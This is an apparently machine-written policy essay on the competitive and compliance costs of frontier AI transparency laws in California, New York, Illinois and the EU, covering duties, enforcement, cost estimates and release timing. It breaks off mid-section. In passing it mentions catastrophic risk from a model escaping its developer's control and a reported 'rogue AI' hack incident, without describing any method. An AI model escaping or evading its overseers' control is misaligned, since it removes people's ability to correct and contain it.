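# What transparency and disclosure laws cost frontier AI developers in competition

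## What the laws require, and how they could cost a developer ground

Frontier AI transparency laws require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they guard against catastrophe, report serious incidents to a public authority, and disclose some of their safety test results. California passed the first such American law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed very similar laws, and the European Union (EU) pursues similar aims through its AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice.

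The main complaint against these laws concerns competition, and most critics have China in mind as the rival. *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) argues that costly state rules will hobble the American effort to lead the world in AI. But the paper criticizes state AI regulation in general. State legislatures introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). Only a handful of those deal with frontier models. Whether they weaken a developer's competitive position depends on what they require and which developers they cover.

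### Frontier models, and why governments settled on disclosure

In these laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with an extremely large amount of computation. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, each a single addition or multiplication, and applies it to "foundation models", which learn from a broad set of data, produce general output and adapt to many different tasks. A modern AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second at full speed, so one chip would need more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand chips would need about four months.

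That is why so few companies build such models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. Their main foreign competitors are Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Its successor, SB 53, drops that requirement and relies on disclosure instead.

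Between the two bills, Newsom convened a working group whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supplied the reasoning for the second, under the motto "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, describes a dilemma about evidence in which acting early may lock in rules that do not work and waiting may leave the public exposed. Disclosure lets legislators act early without guessing which rules will work. The companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and the state checks it. The idea also has free-market support. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

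The bill's backers also made concessions to its opponents, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed in September 2025. They dropped independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the amended bill, but two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

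### The duties in California and Europe

SB 53 has two tiers of duties. Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report gives a contact point, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use, which is little more than a product page would contain. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

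A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run), and how it handles risks from using its models inside the company. The framework concerns "catastrophic risk", defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

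A large developer's transparency reports must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, the developer sends a summary of its risk assessments of internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, which keeps the summary confidential.

SB 53 only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, according to the Assembly committee's description. It sets no safety standard, but a company that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties but no fine for breaching them.

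The EU's AI Act binds any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. For the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", it adds four broadly worded duties: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping it secure. The safety and security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice sets out these duties in more detail and applies only to these models. A company that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did, must show by other means that it complies with the Act, and the European Commission has told such companies that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

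| | SB 53 (California) | EU Code, safety and security chapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | 10^25 operations, or designation by the EU's AI Office |
| Safety framework | Public, on the developer's website; yearly review; material changes public within 30 days, with reasons | Complete at least two weeks before launch; unredacted copy to the AI Office within five business days |
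| Report on each model | Transparency report, public, before or at release | Model report to the AI Office before release; public summary only where needed to reduce risk |
| Serious incidents | To the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Testing | No particular test; the developer describes its own practice | Evaluations compulsory, with independent outside evaluators for most new models |
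| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Most of what California requires developers to disclose goes to the public, while most of what the Code requires goes to a regulator. Competitors anywhere can therefore read a Californian safety framework, apart from any redacted trade secrets, but not a model report submitted to Brussels. Unlike SB 53, the Code also commits signatories to develop and deploy a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they must write down beforehand, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That rule could delay a release in a way that a duty to publish a document alongside the release could not.

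The penalties also differ in scale. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, although violations can add up. The European ceiling would be €15 million for the same company and $600 million for one with $20 billion in revenue.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) took its final form on 27 March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The thresholds are the same, and the framework and transparency report requirements differ by little more than a few verbs, as Gluck shows in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. New York's additions are mostly administrative. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing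 a disclosure statement that names its owners, and it must pay a share of the cost of the new office that receives the filing. The penalty for failing to file is up to $1,000 a day, and the penalty for other violations is up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The office can also write regulations, including new reporting requirements, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York's duties could grow without another vote, while California's definitions change only through the legislature.

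Illinois went furthest. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. It repeats the core of California's law, adopts New York's 72-hour deadline, disclosure statement, fees and penalties, and includes whistleblower protections like California's. It also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to check whether they comply with the framework requirements. They must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. No other state requires such an audit of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), so a company that already complies in California would pay in Illinois mainly for the auditor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI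 Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as a de facto national standard, since developers release the same models nationwide.

### Where enforcement stands

In early December 2026, only the Californian and European rules are binding. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is responsible for enforcing it. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that his office has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for the state's new AI laws. The most visible step so far was an investigative subpoena that Bonta served on OpenAI on 29 September 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says the subpoena relates to an investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's models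 and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. It also mentions broader monitoring of the industry's compliance with California law.

The subpoena may not involve SB 53. Three weeks earlier, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the statute didn't cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, thinks this was a mistake. If Pho is right, the subpoena tests other California laws and provides little evidence of how SB 53's penalties would affect a company.

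In the EU, new models have had to meet the rules since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers, such as demanding information or recalling a model, on 2 August 2026. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois act takes effect the same day, but of its main duties, only the disclosure statements and whistleblower rules apply at first. The framework and audit requirements apply from 1 January 2028.

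These requirements could still change. California has returned to audits, and WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that create a state-recognised system of AI auditing. Meanwhile, an executive order of December 2025 set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court. When KPMG updated its *State AI Safety Laws* in August 2026, it was still unclear whether the three frontier laws would face such a challenge. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on AI development for three years, but its section on frontier models has the same main elements as the state laws, so a developer might end up having to give the federal government much the same documents.

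### Which companies the laws reach

Companies rarely publish how much computation they used to train a model, so it is hard to tell who has crossed SB 53's threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, relies on outside estimates from the research group Epoch AI. As of May 2026, Epoch tracked three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover two companies. Yet Kodama and Chen had already named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, "and others", as companies under regulation.

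Some of this is only wording, because Kodama and Chen's sentence refers to Californian and EU law together. The EU threshold is ten times lower, so a company could belong on their list without having reached 10^26. But the Californian statute also counts differently from an outside observer. Its total includes the computation a developer uses to modify a model after the original training run, as Gluck notes, and developers now do a great deal of that. It also covers a developer that has only begun to train a model meant to exceed the threshold, and outsiders may not have heard of that model. A model may also be missing from Epoch's list because outsiders have too little information about it.

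Epoch's figure of three models is best read as a minimum. CSIS also makes two errors about the statute. It dates the start of SB 53 to January 2027, a year late, and it treats $500 million in revenue as a condition for any coverage, when that threshold only separates the heavier duties from the lighter ones. SB 53 very probably binds all four companies that Kodama and Chen name, though public estimates do not settle this for Google and Anthropic. KPMG expects that the number could rise rapidly before 2030. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to change the definitions, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to choose which companies to include.

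The laws also apply to developers based elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means more or less every major frontier developer. The EU's AI Act applies to any large enough model on the EU market. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral among the signatories of the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

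### What counts as losing ground

The competitive cost of a mandate is the ground a developer loses to a rival, compared with what would have happened without the mandate. Suppose a developer would have led its nearest rival by six months, and the mandate alone cuts that lead to five and a half. The competitive cost is half a month. If the rival also buys more chips and the observed lead falls to four months, the competitive cost is still half a month, and the other month and a half of lost lead comes from the chips. So a shrinking lead is not in itself evidence against a law, and a large compliance bill isn't either if the rival has to pay the same one. The competitive cost could be negative if, for example, disclosure won a developer customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

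The added cost of a mandate also depends on what the developer would have spent or disclosed anyway. A company might already publish a system card with each model, a long document on the model's capabilities, its risks and how the company tested it, and the testing and writing might take a team ten weeks. SB 53 accepts a system card as the transparency report if it contains the required items, so the company may only need to add a passage about outside evaluators and pay a lawyer to check the whole document. If that takes three days, the duty adds three days of work to the ten weeks the team would have spent anyway.

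Much of SB 53 writes down practices that major developers already claim to follow, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Supporters of the law rely heavily on this point, and it is a strong one for the biggest companies. But developers may not follow every practice they claim to. CSIS cites the 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A company that promises such tests in its framework but has not been running them now has to start or publicly weaken the promise.

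The baseline can also change over time. A company that publishes system cards today might, without the law, have stopped next year because a competitor had stopped. From then on, the law's added burden is the full ten weeks, because the company can no longer stop. No one can observe what the company would have done without the law, so estimates of the burden depend on assumptions about voluntary disclosure. Someone who thinks it is stable will find that SB 53 adds almost no burden, while someone who expects competition to erode it will find the law more burdensome and also more useful.

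There are five ways in which a mandate like this could cost a developer ground:

- The developer spends money and staff time on compliance that a rival spends on its next model.
- It releases a model later because a report, an evaluation or a legal review is not finished.
- Rivals use what it discloses to copy its methods, a loss that accounting researchers call a proprietary cost.
- News of an incident or a bad test result puts off customers and investors, or attracts lawsuits.
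- Firms race differently once they can see how advanced and how careful the others are, and this could make them hurry or let them slow down.

The effect of each of these depends on who the rival is. Google and OpenAI are subject to the same statutes, so a burden that falls equally on both gives neither an advantage over the other. But burdens can be unequal. A fixed expense weighs more on the smaller company, a start-up with under $500 million in revenue is exempt from most of SB 53, and a developer that has an incident to report suffers more than one that has none. Leaked information also partly transfers an advantage from one American firm to another, as when Google learns from OpenAI's disclosures.

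If disclosure laws delayed every American release by a week, no American developer would fall behind another, but all of them would lose a week to a Chinese competitor that did not comply. Frazier and Thierer's argument depends on this comparison with foreign competitors, so evidence about American firms overtaking one another is not relevant to it.

Chinese developers are not as clearly exempt as the argument usually assumes. The statutes set their thresholds by computation and revenue and do not mention nationality. In practice, a state attorney general might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American office, and some Chinese models appear to fall below the thresholds anyway. None of the three models that Epoch lists above 10^26 operations is Chinese. DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed American policymakers in January 2025, reportedly cost only about $6 million to train, although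 CSIS notes that the experiments leading up to it seem to have cost far more. An American company with an equally cheap model would also escape SB 53.

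## The cost in staff and money

No one seems to have published an estimate of what it costs a developer to comply with SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act, the Illinois act or the final EU Code. Three published estimates come close, but each covers an earlier proposal that lawmakers or officials later rewrote or abandoned. The estimates come from people with different leanings, but all three suggest small costs for a company able to train a frontier model, from a few hundred staff hours a year to about €1.4 million per model.

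### An estimate for a draft of the EU's AI Act

In December 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, the think tank The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with the strictest version under discussion. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) covers Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which would have required developers of general-purpose models to test them with the help of independent experts, write extensive technical documentation and run a quality management system (a standing set of internal procedures for staying within the rules). The EU never adopted the article.

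The calculation divides the extra cost of compliance by the cost of building the model. The Future Society estimated that a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold California later chose, would cost €1.99 billion to build. That total consists of €1.36 billion for chips, €583 million for networking and other hardware, €41 million for a year's salaries and €9 million for electricity.

Compliance costs about €1.4 million. Three extra operations and legal officers on €200,000 a year and two extra specialist testers on about €425,000 a year work full time for five and a third months, which costs €644,000. Each round of outside examination costs about €216,000, which covers experts for 30 days at $3,000 a day, one and a half of the developer's own staff to help them for three months, and a flat €30,000 support fee to the experts' firm. The Future Society assumed that nine in ten models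 of this size would fail the first round and need a second, so it counted 1.9 rounds, or €410,000. The remaining €360,000 pays for the documentation and the quality management system, a figure The Future Society adapted from the European Commission's estimates for high-risk AI systems. The total is 0.07 percent of €1.99 billion. For a model a hundred times smaller, the share rises to 1.34 percent.

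The Future Society wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were discussing, and it used this result to argue for them. It chose high salaries and a high failure rate so that nobody could accuse it of underestimating the cost. Any bias would show in the €1.99 billion it divided by, which includes the full price of the chips, although a developer can train many models on them. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a January 2026 paper from the Institute for Law and AI, puts the cost of training a model at that threshold at roughly $100 million in 2023. €1.4 million (about $1.5 million) is 1.5 percent of that, some twenty times the published share. But the cost of a single training run leaves out salaries and failed experiments, so a fair figure probably lies between the two.

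About three quarters of the €1.4 million is for evaluations, and SB 53 doesn't require any particular evaluation. The relevant cost for a Californian developer is the €360,000 of paperwork, and a company that already publishes a safety framework has done some of that. The estimate fits the EU Code better, because the Code makes evaluations compulsory. A developer that released four models of this size in a year would pay €4.2 million for evaluations and €360,000 for paperwork, assuming that none of its existing testing counts.

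### Estimates in hours

The US government's estimate covers only the cost of reporting. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from companies building powerful AI models, and in September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for doing so (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have required any American company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or acquired a large enough computing cluster, to notify the bureau every quarter. The bureau would then have sent questions about the company's training plans, its protection of model weights and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The company would have had 30 days to answer. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

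The bureau estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying, and that between zero and 15 companies met the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's time. The bureau didn't explain the 5,000-hour figure, but it had some basis for it, since it had required companies to complete a survey on the same subjects in January 2024.

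Three trade groups objected in letters dated 11 October 2024. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, wrote that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, said quarterly reporting would take considerably more time than the bureau had assumed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) gave the best reason for doubting the estimate. Each report would need contributions from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them and forecast customer demand, and from the lawyers who support them. If those five groups share 333 hours across four reports, each group gets about 17 hours per report, which seems low.

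Yet none of the three offered its own figure, though all cited their members' experience. All three wanted annual or half-yearly reports instead of quarterly ones, so they had a strong reason to publish a high figure if members had supplied one. The Chamber also mistakenly called 333 hours the bureau's maximum. That figure is the lowest possible average, because it divides 5,000 hours by the largest possible number of companies. If only five companies had qualified, the average would have been 1,000 hours.

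Will Rinehart, an opponent of New York's RAISE Act, works at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the free-market think tank that also published *Regulating the Frontier*. He asked leading language models to read the act as it stood in June 2025 and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply (*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, 2025). Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year, so by these estimates the first year would take between half a full-time employee and one and a third.

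It's hard to give these numbers much weight, because the models had no developer's time sheets to work from. They could only list the tasks in the bill and attach a plausible number of hours to each. Rinehart takes the wide range as a sign that the law's costs are unpredictable, but the range could just as well come from the method. In earlier work he compared language models' estimates for three AI bills with official ones. The models' estimates were similar for initial costs and higher for ongoing costs, and he suggested that the officials might be too optimistic. That follows only if the models were right, and he had no record of actual costs to check them against. He later used the same method on a Californian bill about automated decisions and got a similar spread, between $2 million and $6 million per firm over a decade (AEI, 2025).

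Still, the estimate is useful as an upper bound. Rinehart opposed the bill, yet his highest figure is under one and a half employees. The bill he assessed also required more than the final law. It included mandatory testing procedures, regular outside audits and a ban on deploying "unreasonably" risky models, most of which New York later dropped.

His figure also counts work that developers would do anyway, so it overstates the added cost for nearly every developer. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who sponsored the bill, argued that it "will not require many changes" from most AI companies. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily (reproduced in the dataset *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026).

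### A worked example

At a generous $200 an hour, the 2,810 hours at the high end of Rinehart's range would cost $562,000, or 0.11 percent of revenue for a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold. That rate comes to $416,000 for a full-time year, close to what The Future Society allowed for its most expensive specialists.

The table shows the effect of changing each assumption alone, then of combining the expensive ones. It uses 500 hours for each further model (three people for a month), $1,000 an hour for outside lawyers and $1 million for an outside auditor. These are high guesses. The last column uses Anthropic's revenue, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives as $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $67 billion a year at that rate.

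| Yearly effort | Cost | Share of $500 million | Share of $67 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,810 staff hours | $562,000 | 0.11% | 0.0008% |
| The same, plus three further models | $862,000 | 0.17% | 0.0013% |
| 2,810 staff hours, plus 1,000 hours of outside lawyers | $1,562,000 | 0.31% | 0.002% |
| A permanent team of ten | $4,160,000 | 0.83% | 0.006% |
| A permanent team of ten, 1,000 hours of outside lawyers and an auditor | $6,160,000 | 1.23% | 0.009% |

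Converting compliance costs into training time gives a rough measure of how far compliance sets a developer back, which a share of revenue doesn't show. The Future Society estimated that OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips, at $12,500 each, to train GPT-4. A developer that spent $562,000 on chips instead of compliance could buy 45 more, an increase of 0.18 percent. If training speeds up in proportion, a 100-day run would end about four hours sooner. The $6.16 million in the last row would buy 493 chips and save about two days. Frontier developers now use far more chips than OpenAI did for GPT-4, so the same money would save them less time.

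Staff time may matter more than money. The few people who can write a credible assessment of whether a model helps with bioweapons are often the ones who run the tests, so each week they spend on a summary for a state agency takes them away from work on the next model. A company can easily hire more lawyers, but not more of these specialists. The numbers are still modest, since a team of ten is 1 percent of the staff at a company of 1,000. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* estimates that the average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labor costs on regulation-related tasks.

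No developer seems to have disclosed what it spends on complying with these laws or how many people work on it. Anthropic came closest in December 2025, when it became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports. The plan describes how Anthropic evaluates risks, reduces them and would respond to an incident, but not what this work costs. The lack of figures is weak evidence that the cost is low. A developer that found the law expensive and wanted it repealed would have a reason to publish the figures, but developers seldom publish what they spend on any one part of their business.

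### The cost of complying four times

The example so far covers only one law. A large frontier developer that sells everywhere will soon have to comply with rules in three states and the EU, and the added cost depends on how closely those rules match.

The original RAISE Act differed substantially from SB 53. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (October 2025) reports that New York's bill set its threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, while California's law set its threshold at 50. New York's bill also required safeguards against unreasonable risk, including risk from what third parties did with a model, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A developer would have had to write a separate framework for each state's definition. The amendments of March 2026 removed most of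 these differences. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York dropped its own computation-based test for large developers, cut the fines to a tenth of their original size and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, so one set of documents can serve both states.

Even lawyers have had trouble keeping up with changes to these laws. In July 2026, more than three months after New York's amendments, Skadden still listed the state's old 100-person threshold and a $100 million minimum for computing costs. A developer has to pay someone to catch such errors.

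The duties that still differ are small ones, and they recur:

- Large frontier developers must summarise their assessments of risk from internal use every three months for California's disaster agency, again for New York's new office and again for the emergency agency in Illinois. That makes twelve filings a year with much the same content, although Illinois can agree to another schedule.
- New York wants a new ownership statement every two years and Illinois wants one every year.
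- Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format.

Incident deadlines work differently, because meeting several of them costs about as much as meeting the strictest one, and much less than the sum of their separate costs. A developer that must report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours gains almost nothing from California's 15-day deadline, since it has to establish the facts by the third day anyway.

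The EU Code overlaps less with the state laws. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* calls the EU's rules for general-purpose models the closest existing legislation to SB 53 and advises companies to consider the two together. Developers can use the same test results for both. But the Code also requires them to assess whether a model could manipulate people on a harmful scale, which the state laws don't, and it doesn't use the states' numerical cutoff for a catastrophe. Developers also have to write one version for the AI Office and another for the public, and someone has to check that the two agree.

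Suppose California's law takes the full 2,810 hours, New York and Illinois each add a tenth of that, and the EU adds half. The total is 4,777 hours, or about $955,000. Four unrelated laws would take 11,240 hours and cost $2.2 million. The fractions are guesses, but they give a sense of how much the alignment of the state laws saves. The saving is worthwhile, but either total would be small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

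Payments to the states could exceed all of these costs. New York and Illinois make large frontier developers share the cost of the offices that oversee them, but the amounts aren't yet known outside the two governments. For comparison, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* notes that a California bill on children's chatbots would have created a standards board costing the state between $7.5 million and $15 million a year. If New York's office cost as much and four developers split the cost equally, each would owe between $1.9 million and $3.8 million a year, several times the staff cost in the basic example. An office that handles filings from a few companies should cost less, and the states may divide the cost by company size.

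Illinois will also require a yearly audit from 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes, though it can insist on security precautions. The developer therefore has to spend staff time on the audit as well as pay the fee.

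The Future Society's figure of €216,000 for one round of outside evaluation is only a rough guide to the fee for the Illinois audit, in which an auditor checks once a year whether the company followed its own framework and doesn't test every model. The price will depend on how many qualified auditors exist. When California was considering an audit requirement, it planned a late start to give the nascent auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. If only two or three firms qualify by 2028, they can charge high prices. CCIA argues that an audit requirement creates inflexible costs without making anyone safer.

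Anthropic and OpenAI, both large enough that they will have to pay for audits in 2028, seem less worried. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes heavy industry influence on the negotiations that removed an audit requirement from New York's bill, and a fierce lobbying campaign in Illinois that neither company joined. They may have judged the cost bearable, or they may have liked that their competitors would have to pay it too.

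### Attempts at a single federal rule

Congress could end the duplication among states by preempting their laws, either by replacing them with a federal rule or by forbidding them. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that Newsom signed SB 53 only a few months after Congress failed to pass a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. Later in 2025 some legislators considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, and CCIA promoted the idea with the promise of a $600 billion "AI abundance dividend". That figure was for state AI regulation in general, so it is of almost no use for estimating the effect of three statutes that bind a handful of developers.

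The executive order of December 2025 has probably saved frontier developers no work so far. A president can't repeal a state law. The task force that the order created has to persuade a court, and developers must keep complying until the court rules. The order also didn't deter Illinois, which passed its act despite strong opposition from the Trump administration.

The bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would do more, because its three-year ban would stop states from enforcing existing laws as well as passing new ones, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. But since a developer would owe the federal government much the same documents, the ban would save only the extra work for New York and Illinois, which in the example above is 562 hours, or about $112,000 a year. Avoiding the audit and the agency fees would probably save more. After three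 years the states could pass and enforce their own laws again, so a prudent company would keep most of its compliance program.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), that the bill would override some state laws, require no license for evaluators, and let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic supported SB 53 and stayed out of the lobbying in Illinois, so it presumably objects to having several sets of rules, and perhaps to some particular state provisions, more than to disclosure itself.

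The state laws already contain a partial remedy. New York's office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of its own, and Illinois has a broader clause that also covers risk mitigation and audits. Illinois accepts a federal regime only if it includes independent audits, a condition that neither California nor New York imposes, according to Morrison Foerster. Both clauses cover only federal rules, so a report filed in California does not count in New York or Illinois.

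### Smaller developers

The Future Society's figures show why critics worry about small firms. The cost of building a model falls by a factor of 33, from €1.99 billion to €61 million, when training drops from 10^26 operations to 10^24. The compliance cost falls only from €1.4 million to about €820,000, because developers have to write documentation and set up procedures whatever the size of the model or company.

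The cost also takes a smaller share of revenue at larger companies. The $562,000 in the basic example is 2.8 percent of $20 million, 0.56 percent of $100 million, and 0.11 percent of $500 million. This is the argument for the revenue threshold in the state laws. When California's legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million, they cut the heaviest possible burden in this example from 0.56 percent of revenue to 0.11 percent. Companies below the threshold must produce only the short transparency report and a report of any critical safety incident.

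One problem with the threshold is that the cost arrives all at once. A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million goes from almost no duties to all of them, and for a while its burden relative to revenue is about 130 times Anthropic's. The company does have some warning, because the statutes use revenue from the previous calendar year, and Illinois allows 90 days before the first audit duty applies. Even on the most expensive assumptions in the table, the burden is 1.23 percent of revenue, which would hurt a young company without determining whether it survives. Agency fees could add to that if the states split them equally among developers.

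Revenue is also a poor measure of danger or of ability to pay. A well-funded laboratory with no products could spend a billion dollars on a frontier model and owe only the lighter duties. The original RAISE Act would have applied to it, because coverage depended on what a developer spent on computing. CCIA objects that small companies can build models as influential and risky as those of large ones, and that the California and New York laws wrongly single out size. The complaint is odd because CCIA also objects to compliance costs, and the fix would impose them on more companies, but it is right about the gap in coverage. The legislators chose to protect small firms from the fixed cost and accepted that some risky developers would escape the heavier duties.

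### Letting AI do the paperwork

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* gives a reason to expect all these figures to fall. Its two authors, who place themselves on opposite sides of the argument over AI regulation, agree that AI systems will soon do much compliance work cheaply and that cost forecasts that ignore this will be too high.

Their list of tasks covers much of what the frontier laws require. AI systems can already attack other models to look for flaws, and some developers use them for this. AI could also run safety evaluations, watch for incidents, draft and file transparency reports, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators. Duplicate filings, such as one risk summary rewritten for three state agencies, are close to ideal work for a language model. If AI did four fifths of the 2,810 hours, the cost in the basic example would fall from $562,000 to about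 $112,000.

The paper also proposes writing this into law through an "automatability trigger", under which a statute would take effect only once an official had found that an AI tool could do the compliance work well and cheaply enough. It sketches a bill that would punish people who export dangerous model weights without permission. The bill would come into force after the Secretary of Commerce determined that a tool could tell whether a model fell under the act, with error rates of no more than 1 percent and at a price of no more than $10,000 per model. That price is about a twentieth of what The Future Society allowed for one round of outside evaluation. The trigger would cap the cost for every firm, whereas a revenue threshold exempts only small ones.

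None of the three state laws has such a trigger; all start on fixed dates. The paper acknowledges that a trigger could also start a law too late, if dangerous capabilities arrived before the tools did. Officials would have to measure how much a tool saves real companies, which is difficult. And if only a few vendors sold approved tools, they could keep much of the saving.

Some costs will remain even with automation. Certain kinds of red-teaming need people, and guarding a data center is physical work. A legally required waiting period lasts the same number of days however fast the software is. Under the frontier laws, agency fees and the requirement for an independent auditor would remain, though an auditor with good tools might charge less. People would also still need to check filings, because New York and Illinois can fine a large developer for false statements as well as missing ones.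 A company that filed a test result invented by a language model could face a $1 million fine.

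## Delay to model releases

A frontier developer can pay for compliance out of revenue, but it can't recover the time lost when the release of a finished model is delayed. Whether transparency laws cause such delays depends first on when each document is due.

### When each document is due

SB 53 requires only one document for a release, a transparency report due by the day a new frontier model comes out. The statute's text, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, also requires one for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, though the developer's framework explains how it decides what counts as substantial. California's other deadlines don't depend on releases, so a change to the framework, for example, need not delay a launch.

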